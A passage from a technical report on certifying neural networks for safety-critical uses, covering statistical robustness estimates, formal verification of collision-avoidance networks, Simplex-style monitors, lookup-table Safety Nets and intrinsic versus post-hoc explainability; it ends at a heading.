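2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest score that each copy gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again. If they still do not, stop without a result.
4. Work out how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the threshold for a confident error.
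5. Read from the bell curve what share of copies would cross that threshold.

In one example, the wrong-answer scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 96% of disturbed copies should score below it.

The method needs so few copies because it can estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample. To do this, it assumes that the scores still follow the bell curve beyond the range of the data. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ requires a threshold six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 will rarely contain a score beyond four. No check on 1,000 scores can confirm the shape of the curve that far out, although Levy and Katz regard the check in step 3 as a guarantee against treating data as normally distributed when it is not. In their experiments, fewer than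 13% of images gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, the method produced a result for 82% to 90% of images, depending on the experiment.

There is some evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate, but it comes from networks that fail often. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact count of the failing inputs on six small artificial networks, and the two agreed to within one percentage point. Those networks failed on between 10% and 95% of inputs. An error of one point matters little at such rates, but it is 10,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million. For a set of collision-avoidance networks, the exact count had not finished after 24 hours, so there was no exact figure to compare with RoMA's estimates.

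The second tool, gRoMA, extends the estimate from one image to a whole category, such as aeroplanes. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) drew 100 images per category, ran RoMA on each one the network had classified correctly, and averaged the results. The averages ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, but they exclude images the network misclassified without any disturbance, and the network's ordinary test accuracy was 93.7%. The averages also had an error tolerance of five percentage points, so the formal claim for the best category is only that its true figure is probably above about 95%.

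### How many samples a guarantee needs

The tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to n independent measurements that each lie between 0 and 1. The probability that their average differs from the true average by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives n = ln 40/(2t²), or about 1.84/t².

| Permitted error, t | Samples needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
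| 0.05 | About 740 |
| 10⁻³ | About 1.8 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

With 100 images and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives a probability of at most 1.2, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The gRoMA experiment got a useful answer by assuming that the scores lie within five standard deviations of their average, a much narrower range than 0 to 1. That assumption could fail for the rare image that matters. If a network fails on one runway image in 1,000, a sample of 100 will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

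*Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that sampling can miss a small region of catastrophic failures and so certify an unsafe system. It also says that a certificate no longer applies when conditions move outside the tested range, and that developers must repeat the procedure after a material update. Yet it sets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for an emergency-braking network and suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For that target, the inequality requires 1.8 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 58,000 years at a million samples a second.

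Hoeffding's inequality requires far more test images than necessary here, because its bound does not tighten when failures are rare. Under the 3/T rule, with images in place of hours, three billion images processed without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image. A computer that handles 1,000 images a second could process them in five weeks.

Collecting the images would be much harder, because they would have to be independent, correctly labelled and mixed in the proportions that the network will meet in service. A thousand disturbed copies of one photograph do not count as a thousand independent images. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per picture. To support a claim of one error in 1,000 images, developers need only 3,000 images that the network processes without error.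 They can realistically collect that many, but a network with that error rate is safe only if something else catches its mistakes.

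## What can proofs and protective design guarantee for a network nobody understands?

A network's weights define an exact mathematical function, and people can prove facts about that function without knowing what its parts are for. Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that the network's errors do no harm. For some tasks, these approaches give guarantees that no feasible amount of testing could.

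### What a verifier proves

Formal verification starts with a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. In the formulation Kwiatkowska and Zhang use, verification means proving that the network's output f(x) meets the postcondition for every input x that meets the precondition. For a collision-avoidance network, the precondition might be that another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and the postcondition that the network advises a turn.

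A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the set whose output breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the set, including untested ones. A statistical certificate only estimates how many inputs fail. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or disproves the property.

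### Why exact proofs are hard

For any one input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. If the state of every unit were fixed, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and standard methods could quickly check whether any input breaks the property. But a unit may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, so the verifier has to check both cases. Each such unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

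A cleverer method can skip most of these cases in practice, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one, which nobody knows, would also solve a huge family of other hard problems.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. To solve the puzzle, one must set each letter to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or C", holds. For this clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if at least one letter is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results for all n clauses. The total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to verify networks would also be a fast way to solve these puzzles.

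### Bounds and branches

Verifiers save time by calculating limits on the output instead of its exact values. The simplest limits are intervals. Take a network that computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, because the network subtracts a number from itself. Interval arithmetic proceeds as follows:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1.
2. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1.
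3. The difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The limits are correct but loose, since step 3 doesn't account for the two units always having the same value. If the property to check is that the output stays below 0.75, intervals can neither prove nor disprove it, so the verifier has to report "unknown".

A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose a unit's input h lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero). ReLU(h) is then never above the line u(h − l)/(u − l), and never below the line αh for any α from 0 to 1. Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (h + 1)/2 and the output is at most (h + 1)/2 − αh. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a limit of 1, no better than before, but with α = ½ the h terms cancel and the limit is ½, which proves the property. The best modern verifiers search for good values of α automatically.

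To prove that the output stays below 0.1, the verifier has to branch, dividing the inputs into those with h ≥ 0 and those with h < 0. In the first branch, both units pass h through and the output is h − h = 0. In the second, both units give zero, so the output is again 0. Branch-and-bound repeats this process, calculating bounds for each branch and dividing again only where they are still too loose. One split settled both units here. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough to determine the states of all the others.

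### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for many encounters in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. For an early prototype, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side.

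The system had been through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer on inputs between the ones simulated. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. For one property, they tested 42 networks and proved that none ever reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property, about a distant and slower aircraft, took over four days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex proved it for 41 networks but ran out of time on four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations.

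These networks are now an easy test for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows some of its results.

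| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Output stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
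| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after tiny changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the image | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a far larger network, each covering only inputs close to a single photograph. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than that network, but the same tool failed on over a third of their properties because they use more complicated arithmetic than ReLU.

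Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained this way on small photographs of ten kinds of object. One was right on 84% of test images. On 66%, it was both right and provably stable when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, a comparable network was right on 57% and provably stable on 35%.

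Like other programs, verifiers contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The winner gave one, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods.

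Some errors may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network, but a reported proof can't be checked this way. The tool ACT, which made ten errors on other problems, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have lost no points.

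Checkable proofs would remove the need to trust the verifier, which would write out its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program could check. They would also make it less important who wrote the verifier. The competition's runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, and its makers created it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues make such proofs a long-term goal for the competition.

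Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each step, so a borderline counterexample may appear or vanish with the rounding. Earlier competitions allowed some tolerance, so "proved" and "disproved" could in principle both count as correct for the same problem. The 2026 rules accept a counterexample only if it breaks the property without any tolerance when run with one fixed version of the software. For the same reason, a proof about a trained network may not hold after an aircraft maker converts the network for an onboard processor.

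### What a proof leaves open

The value of a proof depends on the property it proves, and someone has to specify that property. Specifying properties is feasible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Even so, one of the ten properties was badly chosen. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, and the researchers then decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

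For a network that detects pedestrians, the precondition would have to be "every image that contains a pedestrian". Nobody can write that as a formula about pixels. Such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector, so there would be little need for the network.

Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead, which means that for one image x and a small number ε, the network gives the same output for every image whose pixels all differ from those of x by at most ε. Attempting this proof would have exposed the flaw in the traffic-light reader whose output changed because of one green pixel, provided that ε was large enough to allow that change. But a locally robust network can still be wrong. For example, a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is robust. A network that recognises pneumonia by which hospital took the X-ray may also be robust, since small changes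 to the pixels may not remove the traces of the hospital. The proof also covers only images close to x, and a pedestrian who takes one step to the left can change thousands of pixels by far more than ε.

Some researchers get closer to verifying meaningful properties by adding a second network that generates images. One benchmark in the competition uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. An image generator placed in front of this network draws the camera view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then check a whole range of positions at once. Nine tools settled all 60 problems in the benchmark. However, the proofs cover only images the generator can draw, and a real camera may capture something else, such as a fuel truck.

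A correct proof about every piece of advice the network gives would not show that two aircraft will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how they move after the advice. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have proved this for simplified collision-avoidance systems by combining the network with a model of the aircraft's motion.

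### Monitors and backup controllers

The Simplex architecture lets a system use a controller that nobody can verify. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it has three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. The safe controller does not have to do the same job as the high-performance one. For example, a backup for a self-driving car might only be able to brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference between the controllers as fundamental to the design.

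Suppose such a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor must apply the brakes once the clear distance ahead falls below 42 metres, plus a margin for acceleration and for delay in the brakes. As long as it does, the car will not hit a stationary object ahead, whatever the network commands, and engineers can prove this without knowing how often or why the network is wrong.

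The proof depends on the physical assumptions. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 42 metres will act too late. For more complicated vehicles, the monitor can calculate every position the vehicle might reach in the next few seconds and switch to the backup while it can still keep the vehicle safe. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system, and a cautious rule will often interrupt the network unnecessarily.

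The monitor also needs data on where the obstacles are. If it gets the clear distance from the same network that missed a pedestrian, it will miss the pedestrian too. A second network may not help much. If two networks each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both will miss the same one only once in a million times. If fog causes both to fail, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such shared faults are common in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or sensors, such as radar to check a camera.

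The problem is harder with several vehicles. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex in which each vehicle has its own monitor and backup, and notes that engineers must then reason about how the vehicles interact. For example, two drones that both climb to avoid the ground may collide.

Neither EASA nor the FAA yet lowers a learned component's assurance level when it has such protection. This caution is reasonable for monitors that rely on learned perception, but harder to justify for a simple monitor whose guarantee holds whatever the network does.

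### Correcting the network's known errors

If engineers can write down the constraints a network's outputs must satisfy, they can also enforce them. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a step after the network that changes any output that breaks a constraint. This step guarantees that all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy their safety constraints. The guarantee covers only those constraints, so a network can still give poor advice that satisfies them.

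A stronger guarantee is available when someone already has the right answer for every input. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to a point on a fixed grid before it reaches the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. Christensen and colleagues use the same idea in their Safety Nets, which also correct the errors that the check finds:

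1. Take a table that gives the right advice at every grid point.
2. Train a network to reproduce the table.
3. Run every grid point through the network.
4. Store each point that the network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a smaller table.
5. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the smaller table, use the stored answer. Otherwise, use the network's.

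The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point by construction. This is true even if the network is bad, though a bad network needs a larger table of errors. The network doesn't have to generalise, because it only receives inputs that developers have already checked. They can therefore test it on its training data, which would normally be a serious mistake.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

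| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement of the networks with the full table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit on current aircraft computers, which have hundreds of megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes or more that a full ACAS X table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. The system returns one of at most nine pieces of advice for each grid point, so a plain list with one byte per point would do the same job in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The networks therefore save no memory on these problems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the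 VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a plain list with two answers per byte would take 17 MiB.

Networks might be worthwhile at full scale, where a single part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points. Christensen and colleagues have not built a Safety Net of that size and present theirs as a demonstration of the method.

### Between the grid points

Testing a network at every point on a grid doesn't guarantee that its outputs are correct between those points. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the correct output is 0 over the whole interval, testing only the endpoints will miss the error.

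Christensen and colleagues avoid this by rounding, so the network never receives a point between grid points, even though the aircraft can be at one. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, or about one every nine degrees, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 30,000 feet, a change of 4.5 degrees misplaces the other aircraft by about 2,400 feet. The Safety Net gives exactly the advice that the table holds for the rounded position, and engineers have to show separately that this advice is safe for the true position. The original systems reduced the problem by blending the scores of neighbouring grid points, which Safety Nets do not do.

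An earlier Safety Net, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, gave a guarantee over continuous regions. Its developers divided the space of encounters into 304,000 boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table everywhere inside. If the verifier failed, the box went into the table of exceptions. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires running a verifier on every box instead of a quick calculation for every point. The developers covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach.

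### Which tasks can do without an explanation

These methods work best where the network replaces a calculation that people already trust. The collision-avoidance tables are one example, and the cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace may be another. An engineer can check such a network against the original calculation, and correct it, without knowing what its units do. This check doesn't show whether the original gives good advice, but engineers knew how to investigate that before there were networks.

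Proofs and protective design can also provide guarantees for much of the control of vehicles and machinery, even when nobody has a table of right answers. It is enough that engineers can state the danger in physical terms, such as a minimum distance or a maximum pressure, that a reliable sensor can measure it, and that a simple backup can bring the system to a safe state. The last condition is easier to meet for a car, which can stop, than for an aircraft on final approach, which has to keep flying.

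Image recognition remains the hardest task to guarantee. Nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian or a tumour looks like, so proofs cover only small changes to particular images. Radar may confirm that something is in the road, but no simple instrument can confirm that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. For such a network, a certifier can draw on test results, the judgement of whoever checks the outputs, and whatever people can find out about how the network produces them.

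## How does an explanation built into a model differ from one made afterwards?

A model has intrinsic explainability if it produces its output using parts that people can read, such as a short list of rules. The model itself then serves as the explanation. A post-hoc interpretation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model's outputs.

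Researchers do not agree on names for this distinction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls readable models "interpretable" and reserves "explainable" for black boxes with a separate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words as synonyms, which Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, find common in research on language models. *NEWRON* (2021) repeats a definition in which interpretability is a passive feature of a model and explainability an active one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) contrasts "intrinsic interpretability" with "post-hoc explainability". A certifier told that a product is "explainable" therefore has to ask whether people can read the model itself or only a separate explanation of it.

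### One score in two plants

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank alarm that adds up points:

| Reading | Points |
|---|---|
| Pressure above 8 bar | 2 |
| Pressure rising by more than 0.5 bar a minute | 1 |
| Temperature above 90 °C | 1 |

The alarm sounds at two points or more. A certifier can work out what it will do for any readings and find faults without running a test. For example, the score gives one point however fast the pressure rises, so if a cool tank is at 6 bar and rising by 5 bar a minute, the alarm will stay silent for another 24 seconds.

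A second plant uses a neural network with the same three inputs. To explain it, an engineer trains a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one, and happens to arrive at the same points score. The score and the network agree on 95 of 100 recorded cases. In the other five, the score reaches two points but the network raises no alarm.

In the first plant, the score and the alarm can't disagree, because the score determines the alarm. In the second, the score doesn't match the network's output in five cases and doesn't show why. The network may have learned to ignore a harmless pressure rise when operators fill the tank, or it may be missing real emergencies. The certifier has to investigate those five cases some other way.

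The 95% figure is also weaker than it looks. If the 100 cases are a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. And if the network had sounded the alarm in only five of them, a surrogate that never sounds it would also have agreed 95 times.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) objects that intrinsically explainable models are simplifications too. This is true, but the first plant's score simplifies the tank, while the second plant's score simplifies the network. Even if the first plant's alarm is wrong about the danger, the explanation still correctly describes why the alarm went off.

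### Rudin's argument

Rudin wants people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Part of the case is that readable models often cost little accuracy. Another part does not depend on the cost:

1. If an explanation matched the model for every input, it could replace the model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. So anyone who still needs the black box has an explanation that differs from it for some inputs.
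3. People cannot know for certain whether the explanation is correct in a given case.
4. They therefore cannot trust the explanation, or the black box that it is supposed to explain.

Rudin writes that explanations made afterwards "must be wrong." For example, an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the model in the other 10%.

Step 1 seems right for surrogates. The six-line network from the section on certification rules reports a runway whenever the image contains any light. That description accounts for all its positive answers, and anyone who read it would reject the network.

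Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of step 2. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation less complex than the model gave the same output for every input, its shortest program would also compute the model, yet be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on at least one input, but the theorem does not show that such differences are common or dangerous. Rao also proves that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

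Step 3 depends on the application. In the second plant, a computer could run both the score and the network and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree. If each sensor can report 200 values, there are only 8 million combinations, so engineers could list every disagreement before the plant opens, which nobody can do for a network that reads images.

A surrogate model built afterwards can reproduce even all of a model's outputs without showing how the model calculates them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate based on race could then reproduce many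 of the scores even if COMPAS calculated them from age and criminal history.

The same could happen at the plant. In a sealed tank, pressure rises with temperature, so a surrogate that uses only temperature might match the predictions of a network that uses only pressure. An engineer who relied on the surrogate would install a backup for the temperature sensor, when the network depends on the pressure sensor.

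Step 4 is sound as a warning against trusting a black box because of its surrogate. It goes too far if it means that nobody can ever trust a black box, since tests and proofs can also justify trust.

### Can a false explanation still be useful?

Some philosophers accept that surrogates are partly false but argue that they can still be useful. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps people understand why pressure rises in a heated tank even though it ignores the effects that gas molecules have on one another.

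Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a good simplification from a misleading one. One answer from the philosophy of science is that a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature, where the forces between molecules hardly matter. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed to meet it because, to save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

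This suggests that an engineer can test an explanation of a network by changing the inputs it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the output stays the same. In the second plant, the score implies that temperature does not matter at 9 bar, so an engineer can vary the temperature at that pressure and check that the network still sounds the alarm. Sullivan doubts that the most popular methods for scoring the importance of inputs would reliably pass such a test.

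The comparison with physics helps developers more than certifiers. Physicists know under what conditions the gas law fails, but for most networks nobody knows when the surrogate fails. A developer can still treat the explanation as a lead and check it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drug discovery, where scientists test in the laboratory whatever an explanation suggests. But a certifier cannot rely on a surrogate that fails under unknown conditions to show that no dangerous behaviour remains.

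### Explanations that leave things out

Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model meant to replicate most of a black box's behaviour, and Rao's theorem makes a similar assumption. But some explanations do not imitate the model. One example is this statement about the network in the second plant: "At 9 bar and rising by 0.8 bar a minute, the alarm sounds at any temperature the sensor can report." The statement is far simpler than the network, and a verifier might be able to prove it. If it is proved, it is never wrong, because it makes no claim about other readings.

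Researchers call this an abductive explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) defines it as a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the output, and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. If a pressure of 9 bar were enough on its own to guarantee the alarm, the explanation would have to leave out the fact that the pressure is rising.

Finding such sets requires proofs, which are hard to produce for large networks. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reported that the approach did not scale to neural networks in practice. *FAME* (2026) has since produced such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small photographs. It uses bounds on the network's outputs instead of calculating them exactly, so an explanation may include more pixels than necessary.

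A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the output, such as "at 7.6 bar, the alarm would have stayed silent". Anyone can check that claim by running the network. The explanation can still mislead, as Sullivan notes, because someone has to choose which of many possible changes to report. If a drop of 5 °C would also have silenced the alarm, a report that mentions only pressure gives the operator a poor idea of what the network responds to.

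Rudin also objects that incomplete explanations may leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Both may correctly mark the important pixels, but neither shows what the network does with them. For a certifier, an incomplete explanation is a less serious problem than a false one, provided that nobody treats it as complete.

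### Faithfulness, plausibility and simplicity

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. "The alarm sounded because the pressure was high" is plausible because high pressure is a good reason for an alarm. But the network may have responded to something else, and asking operators whether the explanation makes sense can't rule that out.

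Explanations can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words on which a model supposedly based its answer. The program highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions. They would still know nothing about how the model works, and the highlights would not help a developer repair it.

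*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that whoever gives an explanation has an incentive to make it plausible, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. The manufacturer seeking certification usually provides the explanation, so the certifier has good reason to ask for evidence of its faithfulness that does not depend on anyone's impression.

Simplicity is a third property. A printout of every weight in a network is faithful but useless to most readers. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, observe that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less well. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, note that even abductive explanations, which are backed by proof, can be too long for people to take in. They produce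 shorter explanations by accepting a high probability instead of a guarantee.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model, and propose grading faithfulness by task or by region of the input space. A manufacturer could then claim that a surrogate model is faithful at pressures below 7 bar, and a certifier could test that claim.

### When a readable model is too big to read

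People may understand each part of a model and still be unable to follow the whole. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. It may be simple enough for a person to work through in a reasonable time, each of its parts may have a meaning that people can grasp, or people may understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always arrives at a single solution.

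A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be easy to follow for a single decision but too large to check as a whole. A tree with 20 questions on each path can have about a million endings. An accident investigator needs to follow only the 20 questions that led to the accident, but a certifier has to consider every ending and in practice cannot read them all. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of the trees it tests.

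A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but these weights can also mislead readers. Lipton points out that the weight for flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. Old people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to be at risk, so vaccination can look harmful if the model leaves out age. The weight accurately describes what the model does, but a reader could easily take it as a fact about vaccines.

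Conversely, a person can work through the six-line network by hand. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) therefore does not claim that decision trees are always simple enough to follow or that neural networks never are.

Many models are also only partly readable. Suppose the first plant adds a line to its score, "sound of a cracking pipe: 2 points", and uses a neural network to detect the sound through a microphone. People can still add up the points, but they cannot see how the network identifies cracking. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues find the same weakness in many networks that designers present as intrinsically explainable. In older language networks, for example, a component called attention gives each position in a sentence a weight, which researchers often read as the importance of the word there. But earlier layers have already mixed information from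 different words, so the weight may partly reflect a neighbouring word. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want built-in explanations to pass the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc ones.

Intrinsic explainability is thus a matter of degree, and Rudin also describes a spectrum. Models like the points score are at one end, because people can see how all the inputs combine. Models with a single readable constraint are near the other end, such as a network built so that higher pressure never turns the alarm off. A certifier may be unable to interpret that network's weights but still knows that the constraint holds for every reading.

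## How do intrinsically explainable models work, and what do they cost?

Developers can make the whole model readable when its inputs come from a table of measurements, because each input, such as a pressure or an age, already means something to people. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so for images and text developers usually build a readable last step on top of an ordinary network.

### Points scores and rule lists

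The tank alarm in the previous section was a points score. Such a model computes

score = w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + … + wₙ·cₙ

where each c is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it does not, and each weight w is a small whole number. The score is sparse if most weights are zero, which leaves people only a few lines to read.

Sparse scores are easy to use but hard to develop. With 46 possible conditions and five permitted weights for each, a developer has 5⁴⁶, or about 10³², scores to choose from. The developer can instead round the weights of an ordinary statistical model, which is quick but can reduce accuracy.

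A rule list has the form "if A, then p₁; otherwise, if B, then p₂; otherwise p₃". *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) gives an example for stroke risk. One line assigns a risk of 47.8% to patients with a cerebrovascular disorder, which affects the blood supply to the brain. The last line assigns 8.7% to everyone not covered by an earlier line. To identify this last group, a reader has to rule out every earlier condition, so a list of 100 simple rules can still be hard to check.

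### Additive models

Points scores treat quantities crudely. The tank alarm gives two points for pressure at 8.1 bar and none at 7.9. A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σfᵢ(xᵢ)

Here E[y] is the expected output, for example a patient's probability of dying, and β₀ is a baseline. Training fits each curve fᵢ to the data, and people can inspect it as a graph. The function g converts the output to a scale on which the contributions add up. For probabilities this scale is usually the log odds, where a total of s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

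*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) used such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A typical patient has a total of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, raising the risk to nearly 14%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 more, raising it to about 30% or more.

A sum of separate curves cannot represent inputs that matter only in combination. The model therefore also includes terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can view as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues' model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pair shows that the youngest cancer patients have the highest risk among cancer patients, while risk rises with age among other patients.

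### The asthma rule

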